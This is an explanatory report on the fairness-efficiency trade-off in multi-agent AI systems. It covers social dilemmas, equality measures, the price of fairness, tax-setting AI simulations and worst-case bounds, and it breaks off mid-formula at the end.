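# The trade-off between fairness and efficiency in multi-agent AI systems

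## What do fairness and efficiency mean for a group of AI agents?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs that act in the same environment and affect one another's results. Researchers judge such a group by its efficiency, meaning how much the members earn in total, and its fairness, meaning how they divide that total. The two can conflict, because the arrangement with the largest total may leave some members with little or nothing, and a more even division may shrink the total.

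The problem is older than AI, and much of its vocabulary comes from economics and operations research. *The Price of Fairness*, by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, starts with the example of air traffic. When bad weather disrupts the day's schedule, the US Federal Aviation Administration has to reallocate take-off and landing slots. Delays cost American passenger airlines an estimated $10 billion in direct operating costs in the year to September 2008, and researchers have designed many schedules that would reduce the total cost. The vast majority had not been implemented when the paper was written, ostensibly because some airlines would be worse off.

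Designers of AI agents face a similar choice when they decide what the agents should maximise. Their terms come mostly from game theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error.

### Agents, policies and games

An agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. In the games relevant here, the reward is usually 1 for eating an apple. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or the probability of each action, based on what it observes. Learning means adjusting the policy to get more reward over an episode, which is one complete play of the game, typically 1,000 steps long.

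The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. Often each agent sees only its surroundings. The separate reward functions make fairness an issue, since agents with one shared reward would have nothing to divide.

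The model does not specify who controls the agents, and results depend heavily on this. Independent learners each adjust their own policy to raise their own reward. A designer can instead train every agent on the group's total reward. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) goes further by having a language model write a single program that every agent runs. Gallego points out that this removes individual self-interest and leaves a problem of coordination and scheduling.

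### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all of them lose if all do. In the simplest version two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and four payoffs describe everything that can happen. Two cooperators get R each (the reward of mutual cooperation). Two defectors get P each (the punishment of mutual defection). If one player defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the exploited cooperator gets S, the "sucker" payoff. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, require four things of these numbers:

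- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being the victim.
- 2R > T + S, so two cooperators earn more between them than a defector and its victim.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both, so there is a reason to defect.

Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have two reasons to defect, greed and fear. Greed is a reason because defecting against a cooperator earns more (T = 4) than mutual cooperation (R = 3). Fear is a reason because cooperating with a defector earns less (S = 0) than mutual defection (P = 1). In Chicken, greed is the only reason to defect, and in the Stag Hunt, fear is.

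Together with R > P, the condition 2R > T + S guarantees that the outcome with the highest total payoff also gives both players the same payoff. A two-player dilemma of this kind therefore has no trade-off between the total and equality, and the players' only difficulty is reaching that outcome. The guarantee doesn't hold with more players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to any number of players by comparing the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors for each possible number of cooperators. Their version keeps the other conditions but has no counterpart to 2R > T + S. A many-player dilemma can therefore have its highest total in a mixed group, where some agents work and others benefit without working.

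In practice, cooperation is rarely a single choice. Fishing sustainably, for instance, takes many small decisions over years. A sequential social dilemma models this as a game with many steps, in which cooperation is a property of whole policies. Leibo and colleagues call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma if it has a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones whose long-run payoffs meet the four conditions. Nobody can work out these payoffs from the rules of a complicated game, so they measured them. They trained peaceful agents in a world with plenty of apples and aggressive agents in a world with few, then matched the two kinds against each other and found that their payoffs had the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

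### Cleanup, Harvest and Gathering

Most experiments on this subject use one of three small games, in which agents move around a grid and eat apples worth 1 each.

In Cleanup, which Hughes and colleagues introduced, apples grow in a field some distance from a river. As waste builds up in the river, the apples grow more slowly, and past a certain level of waste they stop growing. Each episode starts just beyond that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. The cleaner has to leave the field to do this, and whoever is in the field gets the resulting apples. An agent therefore does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if every agent stays there, none of them get any apples.

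Harvest has no such chore, but agents must limit how much they pick. It is based on the commons game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby. In the version of Hughes and colleagues, an empty spot has a 5 per cent chance per step of growing a new apple if at least three others are close by, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one and no chance with none. A patch picked bare stays bare until the episode ends. When Perolat and colleagues trained self-interested agents on this kind of game, the agents learned to pick so quickly that, at the worst point in training, they gathered less than half as many apples as they had at the start, when they moved at random.

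Gathering, the game in which Leibo and colleagues compared peaceful and aggressive agents, is the mildest of the three. Its apples grow back after a fixed delay no matter how many the players take, so over-picking does no lasting harm. Each player also has a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a while. Firing gives no direct reward. It only helps a player keep the apples to itself, and aiming and chasing take time away from eating.

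The rules of these games vary between papers, even when the names are the same. Hughes and colleagues put five agents in Cleanup, let them clean without penalty, and gave them a beam that fines its target 50 and its user 1. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, kept those payoffs but used two agents for their main comparison. Gallego's version has ten agents, who lose 1 each time they use the cleaning beam, and a hit from the other beam fines the target 50 and removes it for 25 steps. The commons game of Perolat and colleagues had the 25-step removal but no fine. Such details determine whether an agent can end an episode with a negative total reward, and the usual measure of equality is sensitive to negative totals.

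### The total and the price of fairness

Collective reward is the sum of all agents' rewards, and researchers often divide it by the number of steps in the episode. Perolat and colleagues called this quantity efficiency, and this report uses the word the same way except when referring to Pareto efficiency.

Pareto efficiency is a weaker idea. In *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, Mendez and Kampik (2025) give the example of Bob, who has a large jacket but would prefer a small one, and Carol, who has a small jacket but would prefer a large one. Swapping is a Pareto improvement because it makes both better off and nobody worse off. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no such improvement remains, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto efficient outcomes. The frontier usually includes both equal and very unequal outcomes, so Pareto efficiency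 cannot settle how much equality is worth. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) notes that the outcome with the highest total and the outcomes selected by two leading fairness rules are all Pareto efficient.

To illustrate the other measures, suppose two agents can earn (0, 10), (3, 5) or (3.75, 3.75). All three outcomes are Pareto efficient, since moving from any one to another leaves one agent with less. The totals are 10, 8 and 7.5, falling as the split becomes more equal, perhaps because sharing a chore wastes some time on walking back and forth.

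Bertsimas and colleagues define the price of fairness as the share of the highest possible total that a fair outcome gives up:

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\text{highest total} - \text{total under the fair outcome}}{\text{highest total}}$$

The price is 0 for (0, 10), 20 per cent for (3, 5) and 25 per cent for (3.75, 3.75). The definition assumes that a central decision maker knows what every party can gain and fully controls the allocation, and that no party's payoff is negative. Under those assumptions, the price lies between 0 and 1, and its maximum depends on the fairness rule and the number of parties.

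With learning agents the highest possible total is generally unknown, so experimenters compare fair agents with other trained agents instead. In the selfish baseline each agent maximises its own reward, and in the group baseline all agents maximise the collective reward. The choice of baseline can reverse a result, so a claim that fairness "improves efficiency" is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. Suppose selfish agents in the example above fight over the apples and end at (2, 2), agents that maximise the total reach (0, 10), and agents that prefer fair outcomes reach (3, 5). The fair agents' total is double that of the selfish baseline but a fifth lower than that of the group baseline.

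### Measures of the division

The Gini coefficient is the commonest measure of inequality. It takes the gap between every pair of agents, averages the gaps, and expresses the result relative to the average reward. Perolat and colleagues turned it into an equality index by subtracting it from 1. If N agents earn x₁ to x_N over an episode, the index is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2N \sum_{i} x_i}$$

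When all agents earn the same positive amount, every gap is zero and E is 1. When one agent takes everything, E is 1/N, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.1 for ten. This is the version used by Perolat and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues, and Gallego, who divide by 2N. Wei and colleagues divide by 2(N−1) instead, so that E is 0 when one agent takes everything. The table compares the two versions for the same rewards.

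| Rewards | Total | Price of fairness | Equality index with 2N | Equality index with 2(N−1) | Worst-off agent | Product of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 10 | 0% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 5) | 8 | 20% | 0.875 | 0.75 | 3 | 15 |
| (3.75, 3.75) | 7.5 | 25% | 1 | 1 | 3.75 | 14.06 |

Equality values from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. A reader who knows N can convert them, because the distance from 1 under the 2(N−1) formula is N/(N−1) times the distance under the 2N formula. This factor is about 1.1 for ten agents and 2 for two agents. Wei and colleagues report an equality of 0.06 for pairs of agents that learned Cleanup from the group's average reward, which looks like almost total inequality, but the 2N formula would have given 0.53 for the same runs.

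The other common measures are rules for choosing an outcome, not scores for equality. Maximin ranks outcomes by the reward of the worst-off agent. It comes from John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to those who have least. In the example, it selects (3.75, 3.75).

Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the rewards, which is equivalent to maximising their product. It rests on a standard that Bertsimas and colleagues trace to the mathematician John Nash, under which a small transfer from one party to another is justified if the gainer's payoff rises by a larger percentage than the loser's falls. A unit of reward therefore counts for more when it goes to an agent that has little. The rule selects (3, 5), whose product of 15 is slightly higher than the next highest, 14.06. It rejects (0, 10) because a reward of zero for either agent makes the product zero.

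Alpha-fairness joins these rules into one family. It maximises

$$\sum_{i} \frac{x_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

with ln xᵢ in place of the fraction when alpha is 1. At alpha = 0 the formula is the plain total, at 1 it is proportional fairness, and as alpha grows without limit it approaches maximin. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, read alpha as the designer's aversion to inequality, so that a vague question about values becomes the choice of one number. In the example, (0, 10) comes out best for any alpha below about 0.25, (3, 5) for values from there up to 2, and (3.75, 3.75) above 2. The switching points belong to this example only. Another set of possible outcomes would have others, so a given alpha does not stand for a fixed amount of equality.

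Logarithms and most powers also fail for rewards below zero, which is a problem in games with fines. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume positive rewards and add a constant to each agent's expected return as a safeguard. The size of such a constant can affect which outcome is selected. In the example, proportional fairness still selects (3, 5) if 1 is added to every reward, but it selects (0, 10) if the constant is above 7.5, because a larger constant shrinks the percentage difference between receiving 0 and receiving 3.

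An outcome is envy-free if no agent would rather have another agent's share than its own. Checking this doesn't require adding up rewards or comparing them across agents. Bob and Carol envied each other before they exchanged jackets but not afterwards, even though their jackets are still different. Envy-freeness is most useful when agents want different things. If they all just want more apples, only an equal division is envy-free.

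### Equal amounts, fair shares and repeated losses

Every version of the equality index treats an equal split as the ideal, but many people would not if the agents differ in ways that matter. Equity is division that takes account of relevant differences such as ability, need or contribution. Its oldest form is Aristotle's principle that people should receive resources in proportion to their existing claims. Mendez and Kampik formalise a version based on need. Equality holds if all agents receive the same amount, equity holds if each receives at least what it needs, and strict equity holds if each receives exactly what it needs. They prove that equality is strict equity when all agents have the same need.

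Equity and equality can conflict in the running example. If the first agent needs 3 and the second needs 5, the outcome (3, 5) is strictly equitable, though its equality index is below 1. The outcome (3.75, 3.75) has a perfect index but leaves the second agent 1.25 short. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) make the same point with taxes in *Fairness over Equality*. Charging every citizen the same sum is equal, but the burden is far heavier for the poor. They argue that methods which push agents towards equal rewards go wrong when the agents have unequal opportunities to earn. A low equality index in such a game may result from how the designer set up the roles rather than how any agent behaved.

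Perolat and colleagues compute the index from what each agent earns within one episode, so averaging it over episodes cannot distinguish agents that take turns from an agent that always loses. If two agents earn (0, 10) in one episode and (10, 0) in the next, and keep alternating, the index with 2N is 0.5 in every episode, even though both agents average 5 over the long run. The index is also 0.5 in every episode if the same agent always gets nothing. Averaging each agent's rewards over many episodes before computing the index shows the difference. Xu and colleagues do something similar when they apply alpha-fairness to each agent's expected return, which is already an average over possible episodes.

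Some agents can lose permanently, because training tends to fix roles. When Wei and colleagues ran standard learners in Cleanup, one agent in each pair did all the cleaning and the other only ate. Agents can instead rotate, taking turns at the less rewarding role. Some programs in Gallego's experiments rotate within an episode, using each agent's number and the game clock to decide whose turn it is to clean. This kind of rotation does show up in the index, because the turns even out before the episode ends.

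### Where the equality index breaks down

Negative rewards distort the equality measure most. In Cleanup, a fine of 50 can put an agent's total below zero. In Gallego's version, a diligent cleaner can get there without being fined, because it loses 1 reward per shot. Suppose two agents finish with −2 and 4. The formula with 2N gives −0.5, outside the range of 0 to 1 that readers expect. If they finish with −4 and 2, it gives 2.5, apparently better than perfect equality. This happens because the formula divides by the agents' total reward, which can be small or negative even when the gaps between agents are large. Gallego reports an average equality of −0.59 for one set of Cleanup runs.

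The index also doesn't measure how much there is to share. In another of Gallego's Cleanup runs, all the agents cleaned and none of them ate. Collective reward was −2.87 per step, an average loss of 287 for each of the ten agents over 1,000 steps, yet equality was 1.00. If everyone earns exactly nothing, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) avoids this by adding a small constant to the average in the denominator of the Gini coefficient, so a group with nothing comes out as perfectly equal. The index can also rise without anyone gaining. If the agents at (3, 5) move to (3, 3), equality rises from 0.875 to 1, although the only change is that one of them is poorer.

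The total, by contrast, ignores how rewards are distributed. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples. Collective reward was very high, because having one fewer picker made it easier to keep the trees alive. The paper therefore multiplies the total by the equality index, so that a group needs both to score well. However, the ranking of outcomes can still depend on which version of the equality formula is used. The outcome (0, 10) scores 5 with 2N in the denominator but 0 with 2(N−1), while (2, 2) scores 4 with either.

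The reward of the worst-off agent is a simpler check. It is zero when a group earns nothing and when one agent in a Harvest group is idle. In the run where everyone cleaned, it was about −300, based on Gallego's figures.

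## When does a fairer division reduce the total?

Fairness doesn't reduce the total when a fair outcome has the highest total, as mutual cooperation does in the two-player dilemmas with 2R > T + S. *The Big Tradeoff averted* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2024) gives the example of two herders who share a pasture. If both graze it lightly, they earn 50 each in the long run. If both graze it heavily, they exhaust it and earn 30 each. If only one grazes heavily, that herder earns 60 and the other earns 20. The totals are 100, 60 and 80, so the outcome with the highest total is also an equal one. Selfish herders still end up with 30 each, because each earns more by grazing heavily, whatever the other does.

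The herders' problem comes from their incentives, and a modest amount of altruism would solve it. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) studies players who each maximise the logarithm of their own payoff plus an altruism weight times the logarithm of the other's. It proves that neither player gains by abandoning mutual cooperation if the weight is at least log(T/R) / log(R/S), which is about 0.2 for the herders.

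### Identical agents can take turns

Now suppose that a lone heavy grazer earned 90 instead of 60. The unequal outcome would have a total of 110, against 100 for light grazing by both, so T + S would be greater than 2R. If the herders play only once, choosing the equal outcome lowers the total by 10, or 9 per cent. If they play repeatedly, they can take turns grazing heavily, so that each averages 55 and the total stays at 110 per round.

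Any number of identical agents can equalize their average rewards without reducing the total by rotating roles. Each of N agents spends 1/N of the time in each role of the best arrangement, so each averages the total divided by N. For example, if ten identical agents earn the most in Cleanup when two of them clean the river, each should clean for a fifth of the time.

A fairness rule selects such a schedule only if the designer applies it to long-run averages. In a single play of the modified herder game, proportional fairness selects light grazing by both herders, because the product of their payoffs is 50 × 50 = 2,500, compared with 90 × 20 = 1,800 for the unequal outcome. When the rule is applied to averages, rotation gives a product of 55 × 55 = 3,025, so the rule selects rotation without reducing the total.

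### A good cleaner and a poor one

Rotation stops being free when the agents differ in ability. The outcomes (0, 10), (3, 5) and (3.75, 3.75) from the previous section can all arise this way. Agent A cleans well and agent B cleans poorly. While A cleans and B harvests, A earns 0 and B earns 10. While B cleans and A harvests, fewer apples grow, so A earns 6 and B earns 0. If A cleans for a fraction p of the time, then

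$$\text{A earns } 6(1-p), \qquad \text{B earns } 10p, \qquad \text{total} = 6 + 4p$$

The total is highest at p = 1, when A cleans all the time and earns nothing. Equal earnings require 10p = 6(1 − p), so A cleans 37.5 per cent of the time. Each agent then earns 3.75, and the total of 7.5 is 25 per cent below the maximum. B does most of the cleaning, although it is the poor cleaner, because it earns more than A for each hour in the field.

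Proportional fairness maximises the product 60p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. The agents take equal turns, earn (3, 5) and lose 20 per cent of the total. The 10 and the 6 only scale the product, so the rule would recommend equal turns whatever those two numbers were. For alpha-fairness in general, the best schedule satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{10}{6}\right)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

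At alpha = 0.5 the agents earn (2.25, 6.25), and their total is 15 per cent below the maximum. At alpha = 2 they earn about (3.38, 4.36), and the loss is 22.5 per cent. By raising alpha from zero, a designer can choose any loss between nothing and 25 per cent.

### Switching costs and indivisible prizes

An agent that changes roles in Cleanup has to walk between the river and the field. Suppose this takes up a tenth of the time and nobody earns anything meanwhile. Two identical agents who rotate then earn 4.5 each instead of 5, so equality reduces the total by 10 per cent even though their abilities are the same. For A and B, equal earnings fall from 3.75 to 3.375 and the loss rises from 25 to 32.5 per cent.

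The time lost in switching can also make rotation not worth starting. With alpha = 0.25, a designer would have A and B rotate if walking took no time, but would leave A at the river permanently if walking took more than about 6 per cent of the time. Under proportional fairness, the designer would still have them rotate, because that criterion rules out leaving A with nothing.

Agents can save time by switching less often. If each switch takes 20 steps of a 1,000-step episode, ten switches reduce the total by 20 per cent. A single switch halfway through reduces it by 2 per cent and still gives identical agents equal earnings. Switching only between episodes, when the agents return to their starting positions anyway, takes no extra time, but then earnings are equal only in the long run. How much fairness reduces the total therefore depends on how soon the agents' earnings have to even out.

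Some rewards come only once and can't be divided. Suppose a single prize is worth 10 to B and 6 to A. The only equal outcome is that neither gets it, which reduces the total to zero. A draw that B wins 37.5 per cent of the time gives each an expected 3.75, the same as rotation did, but one of them still gets nothing. The draw may therefore be acceptable to a designer who wants equal expected rewards but not to one who wants equal results.

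### Transfers

If B can transfer reward to A without loss, differences in ability no longer make a fairer division reduce the total. A cleans all the time, B harvests 10 and gives A half, and both end with 5. The group can first choose the arrangement with the highest total and then decide how to divide it. The Cleanup rules described earlier don't allow such transfers, because an apple rewards only the agent that eats it.

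Transfers can also weaken the incentive to work. Suppose a tax takes a share τ of B's harvest and passes it to A, and B responds by harvesting less:

$$\text{harvest} = 10\,(1-\tau)^{e}$$

The elasticity e measures how strongly B responds to the tax. A tax of 50 per cent always makes the two incomes equal, but the total is 10 × 0.5^e, which is 10 when e = 0, about 7.1 when e = 0.5 and 5 when e = 1. Once e exceeds about 0.42, rotation achieves equality with a higher total than the tax does.

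| Situation | Equal outcome | Total | Price of equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents, free rotation | (5, 5) | 10 | 0% |
| Identical agents, a tenth of the time lost to switching | (4.5, 4.5) | 9 | 10% |
| B cleans poorly, free rotation | (3.75, 3.75) | 7.5 | 25% |
| B cleans poorly, a tenth of the time lost to switching | (3.375, 3.375) | 6.75 | 32.5% |
| B cleans poorly, lossless transfers | (5, 5) | 10 | 0% |
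| B cleans poorly, a tax with e = 1 and no rotation | (2.5, 2.5) | 5 | 50% |
| A single indivisible prize, no transfers | (0, 0) | 0 | 100% |

A fairer division reduces the total when two conditions hold. First, the agents differ in ability, lose time by switching roles, or compete for something that can't be divided. Second, they can't transfer reward to each other, or can do so only by weakening the incentive to earn it.

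These prices are measured in apples, which assumes that each apple is equally valuable to everyone. If an agent's reward were the square root of the number of apples it ate, the highest total reward A and B could reach would be 4, with A eating 2.25 apples and B eating 6.25. Equal rotation would give them 3.87, so the price of equality would drop from 25 per cent to 3 per cent. Letting B eat everything would give only 3.16. Whether a trade-off appears can therefore depend on whether a researcher adds up goods or the benefit that agents get from them.

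### Okun's leaky bucket

The best-known example of a transfer that reduces the total is the leaky bucket in the economist Arthur Okun's *Equality and Efficiency: The Big Tradeoff* (1975). The Incidental Economist's *Okun's leaky-bucket experiment* reproduces the passage. Okun compared the poorest 20 per cent of American families, whose after-tax incomes averaged about $5,000 in 1974, with the richest 5 per cent, who averaged about $45,000. Because there were four times as many poor families, an extra tax of $4,000 on each rich family could in principle fund a grant of $1,000 to each poor one. But the money is carried in a leaky bucket, so some of it is lost on the way. Okun asked readers how large a leak they would accept before rejecting the plan, and said that no answer was right or wrong. His own limit was 60 per cent, at which each poor family would receive $400.

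Rotation between A and B is also a leaky bucket. For every 10 apples that B gives up by cleaning, A gains only 6, a leak of 40 per cent. Handing over apples is better than rotation if less than 40 per cent of them are lost. Both methods would fall within Okun's limit, but he set it for families whose incomes differed by a factor of nine. The same person might tolerate less waste to close a smaller gap.

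Blank (2002), in *Can Equity and Efficiency Complement Each Other?*, lists the four leaks that Okun identified: administrative costs, changes in work effort, changes in saving and investment, and changes in attitudes, such as the motivation to gain skills. She agrees that many real transfers leak. According to one summary she cites, the government had to spend almost $2 to raise family incomes by $1 in American welfare experiments of the 1970s, mostly because recipients worked less. Her lecture also includes an estimate that each dollar of US tax revenue cost the economy a further 13 to 24 cents.

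Okun called the conflict "inescapable", and Blank disputes this with a simple piece of accounting. Taxpayers may lose income L_t because they respond to the tax, and recipients may lose income L_r because they respond to the benefit. Administration costs C. Taxpayers may also gain G from the reduction in poverty, for instance through lower crime. The transfer lowers total income only if

$$L_t + L_r + C > G$$

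The sum transferred is left out because it moves from one group to the other. Blank finds three kinds of transfer with a small L_r or a later payoff: support for people who cannot change their behaviour, programmes that require certain behaviour in return, and spending that works as an investment, such as health care, food or schooling for poor children. Her case is weaker on the taxpayers' side, because she assumes that G is positive and leaves L_t aside, though she accepts that L_t is almost surely above zero.

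Two of Blank's cases, conditional payment and investment, have counterparts among AI agents. If B gives A five apples whatever A does, a selfish A has no reason to clean, and the apples stop growing. If B pays only while A cleans, the payment works as a wage, and both earn more than they would if nobody cleaned. Investment can help because agents learn. If practice made B better at cleaning, so that A earned 8 instead of 6 while B cleaned, the price of equality by rotation would fall from 25 to 11 per cent.

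Evidence on government spending supports the distinction between investment and other transfers. In *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2019) divided each policy's value to its recipients by its net cost to the government, including long-term effects on the budget. The ratio averaged above 5 for spending on the health and education of low-income children, and many of these policies paid for themselves. For policies aimed at adults, it was generally between 0.5 and 2. At 0.5, recipients get 50 cents' worth of benefit for each dollar of net cost.

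### Starting from waste

Zeytoon-Nejad accepts that the trade-off is hard to avoid in most settings but describes five ways to advance equality and efficiency together:

- In a recession, a government can direct tax cuts to the poor, who spend more of each extra dollar and so revive demand faster.
- It can help talented people who could not otherwise afford an education.
- It can time increases in the minimum wage for periods when unemployment is below its natural rate, the lowest rate that does not push up inflation.
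- It can get the users of a shared resource to cooperate.
- It can encourage charity through tax breaks.

The five arguments are not equally well supported. For the first, Zeytoon-Nejad cites an estimate that a stimulus aimed at the poorer half of Americans raises demand two to three times as much as a blanket one. He gives no comparable figure for student loans, but argues that their benefits probably exceed their cost because the benefits are long-lasting. He concedes that well-timed minimum-wage increases do more for efficiency than for equality. His example of cooperation is the herder game, where cooperating raises the herders' total earnings but doesn't make the division more equal, since each herder earns the same as the others whether they ruin the pasture or preserve it.

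Most of these proposals start from some kind of waste, such as idle factories, untrained talent or an overgrazed pasture. A group that wastes resources is inside its Pareto frontier, so it can raise both the total and equality. Andersen and Maibom (2020), in *The big trade-off between efficiency and equity*, studied data on OECD countries from 1970 to 2014. They found that most of the countries were off the frontier, but that there was a trade-off along the frontier itself. Earlier comparisons had seemed to refute Okun because they showed that countries with higher incomes tend to be more equal. Andersen and Maibom explain, in a passage quoted in the post *Efficiency versus Equity*, that history, institutions and politics can all keep a country away from the frontier.

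The choice of baseline can also reverse a result, depending on how far the baseline is from the frontier. Selfish agents that strip a Harvest map bare are far inside the frontier, so a fairness motive that restrains them can raise their total, but it can't do so for agents that already earn the highest possible total.

### The AI Economist

The loss from a tax is hard to calculate when agents respond to both the tax and one another. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained agents to find these responses by trial and error. Four agents collected wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for coins. Depending on their skill, they earned between 11.3 and 22.2 coins per house. Each agent's reward rose with its coins, at a diminishing rate, and fell with its labour.

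Each 1,000-step episode contained ten tax periods. A planner set a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each period, and the simulation divided the revenue equally among the agents at the end. The planner was also a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and its goal was to maximise equality times productivity. Equality was the index with 2(N−1) in the denominator, and productivity was the agents' total coins. Productivity differs from this report's collective reward because it doesn't count the effort that agents save when they work less.

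Without taxes, the less skilled agents gathered materials and sold them to the more skilled ones, who built the houses. The learned taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent compared with this untaxed baseline. Zheng and colleagues also tested complete redistribution, which gave every agent the same income but made the economy very unproductive.

The strongest competitor was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and the elasticity of income. The learned taxes scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez taxes on equality multiplied by productivity. Under the Saez taxes, the most skilled agent gathered more of its own materials and built less, so it bought less from the poorer agents. The learned taxes preserved more of this trade, which spread income even before redistribution. This happened even though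 some agents learned to reduce their tax bills by alternating between periods of high and low income.

In the next version of the study, *The AI Economist* (2021), Zheng, Trott and colleagues reported smaller gains over the Saez formula, of 12 per cent with four agents and 8.6 per cent with ten. When the planner maximised the agents' utilities, with more weight on those with low incomes, the gains were 8 and 2 per cent. In a simpler economy that met the formula's assumptions, the learned taxes closely matched the formula's. The formula did worse in the larger game partly because it treats each agent's response as independent. A standard regression put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of around 3. Productivity was always highest, and equality lowest, without taxes. Zheng and colleagues warned that their results were not ready for use as real policy.

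*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of the tax systems depends on how welfare is measured and how the simulated agents can respond. The measure mattered in the 2021 results, where Saez taxes always beat a version of the US federal schedule on weighted utility, but the federal schedule often won on equality times productivity. High taxes might look worse if agents could emigrate or hide income.

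The later *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained networks with language models. A small Llama model simulated 100 workers with different skills and biographies, and another instance of the model, the planner, proposed the taxes. In the experiments, the planner's taxes raised welfare less than Saez taxes did, although the abstract reports an improvement over Saez. In the test with the seven US tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent over the federal rates, compared with 114 per cent for a Saez-style schedule. Across the two main tests, the planner came within 10 to 35 per cent of the Saez result. The comparison favoured Saez somewhat, because the search for the Saez schedules began from the planner's solution. Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a group of three, two workers repeatedly put each other in charge,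 and the third ended up with about 25 per cent less utility than the other two.

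## How large can the loss be in the worst case?

The losses in the examples so far range from nothing, for identical agents that take turns, to the whole total, for an indivisible prize. In *The Price of Fairness* (2011), Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis asked how large the loss can get when little is known beyond the number of agents, n. In their model, a central planner chooses from a set of feasible outcomes, each of which gives every agent a reward. The worst case is the set in which choosing the fair outcome loses the largest share of the highest possible total.

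Two assumptions keep the worst-case loss below 100 per cent. The first is that the planner can mix outcomes, for example by rotation or lottery, and apply the fairness rule to the averages. The second, which later work drops, is that all agents have the same maximum reward, meaning the most an agent could earn if the planner ignored everyone else. The first assumption matters even for two agents. In the modified herder game, a single play under proportional fairness loses 9 per cent of the total reward, which is more than the limit for two agents when the planner can mix outcomes.

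### The bounds for equal maximum rewards

Under these assumptions, the price of fairness is at most

$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n} \ \text{ for proportional fairness}, \qquad 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \ \text{ for maximin}$$

Bertsimas and colleagues extended this in 2012 to every alpha-fair rule with alpha above zero:

$$1 - \min_{1 \le x \le n} \frac{x^{1+1/\alpha} + n - x}{x^{1+1/\alpha} + (n-x)\,x}$$

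Setting α to 1 gives the first formula, and letting α grow without limit gives the second. In large groups, the share of the total that is guaranteed to remain shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(1+α)), which is 1/∛n for α = 0.5, 1/√n for proportional fairness, and 1/n for maximin.

| Agents | Alpha = 0.5 | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, tight bound | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
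| 2 | 6.8% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 33.7% | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 64.3% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

The figures for alpha = 0.5 and the 2011 figures are upper limits that can be slightly higher than the true worst-case loss. The other two columns are exact, because some set of outcomes loses that much.

### Nine agents on three links

A small computer network shows where the formulas come from. Bertsimas and colleagues use such networks to show that their bounds are nearly exact. Suppose nine agents send data over three links, each with a capacity of 1, and each agent's reward is its transmission rate. Three of the agents use one link each, all different, and the other six each use all three links. Any agent could reach a rate of 1 if it had the network to itself, so the maximum rewards are equal.

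The total rate is highest, at 3, when the three short-route agents send at full rate and the six long-route agents send nothing. Proportional fairness gives every agent the same amount of capacity, a third of a unit. A short-route agent can then send at a rate of 1/3, but a long-route agent sends at only 1/9 because it has to spread its capacity over three links. The total is 3 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/9 = 1.67, which is 44 per cent below the maximum. This loss equals the bound for nine agents.

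With 100 agents, the worst network has ten links and ninety long-route agents. Its highest total is 10, but its fair total is only 1.9. In general, the highest total in these networks is √n, while the fair total stays just below 2. The loss grows with n because a larger group can include more long-route agents, and each of them blocks more short-route agents.

The loss is larger under maximin because it equalises the rates instead of the capacity. On the three-link network every agent gets 1/7, for a total of 1.29 and a loss of 57 per cent. The worst network for maximin has five links and four long-route agents, with a loss of 64 per cent.

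A low alpha can also reduce the worst-off agent's reward. On three links, this agent gets 1/7 under maximin, 1/9 under proportional fairness and nothing when the total is maximized. Bertsimas and colleagues bounded this shortfall too. In the worst case, the ratio of the smallest reward under an alpha-fair rule to the smallest reward under maximin shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/α). Raising alpha from 1 to 2 therefore improves the guarantee from order 1/n to order 1/√n.

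The 2011 bound for proportional fairness is exact only when n is a square number. The worst network has √n links, and for ten agents that would be 3.16 links. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* corrects this. For three or more agents its result is equivalent to rounding √n to the nearest whole number m, which gives

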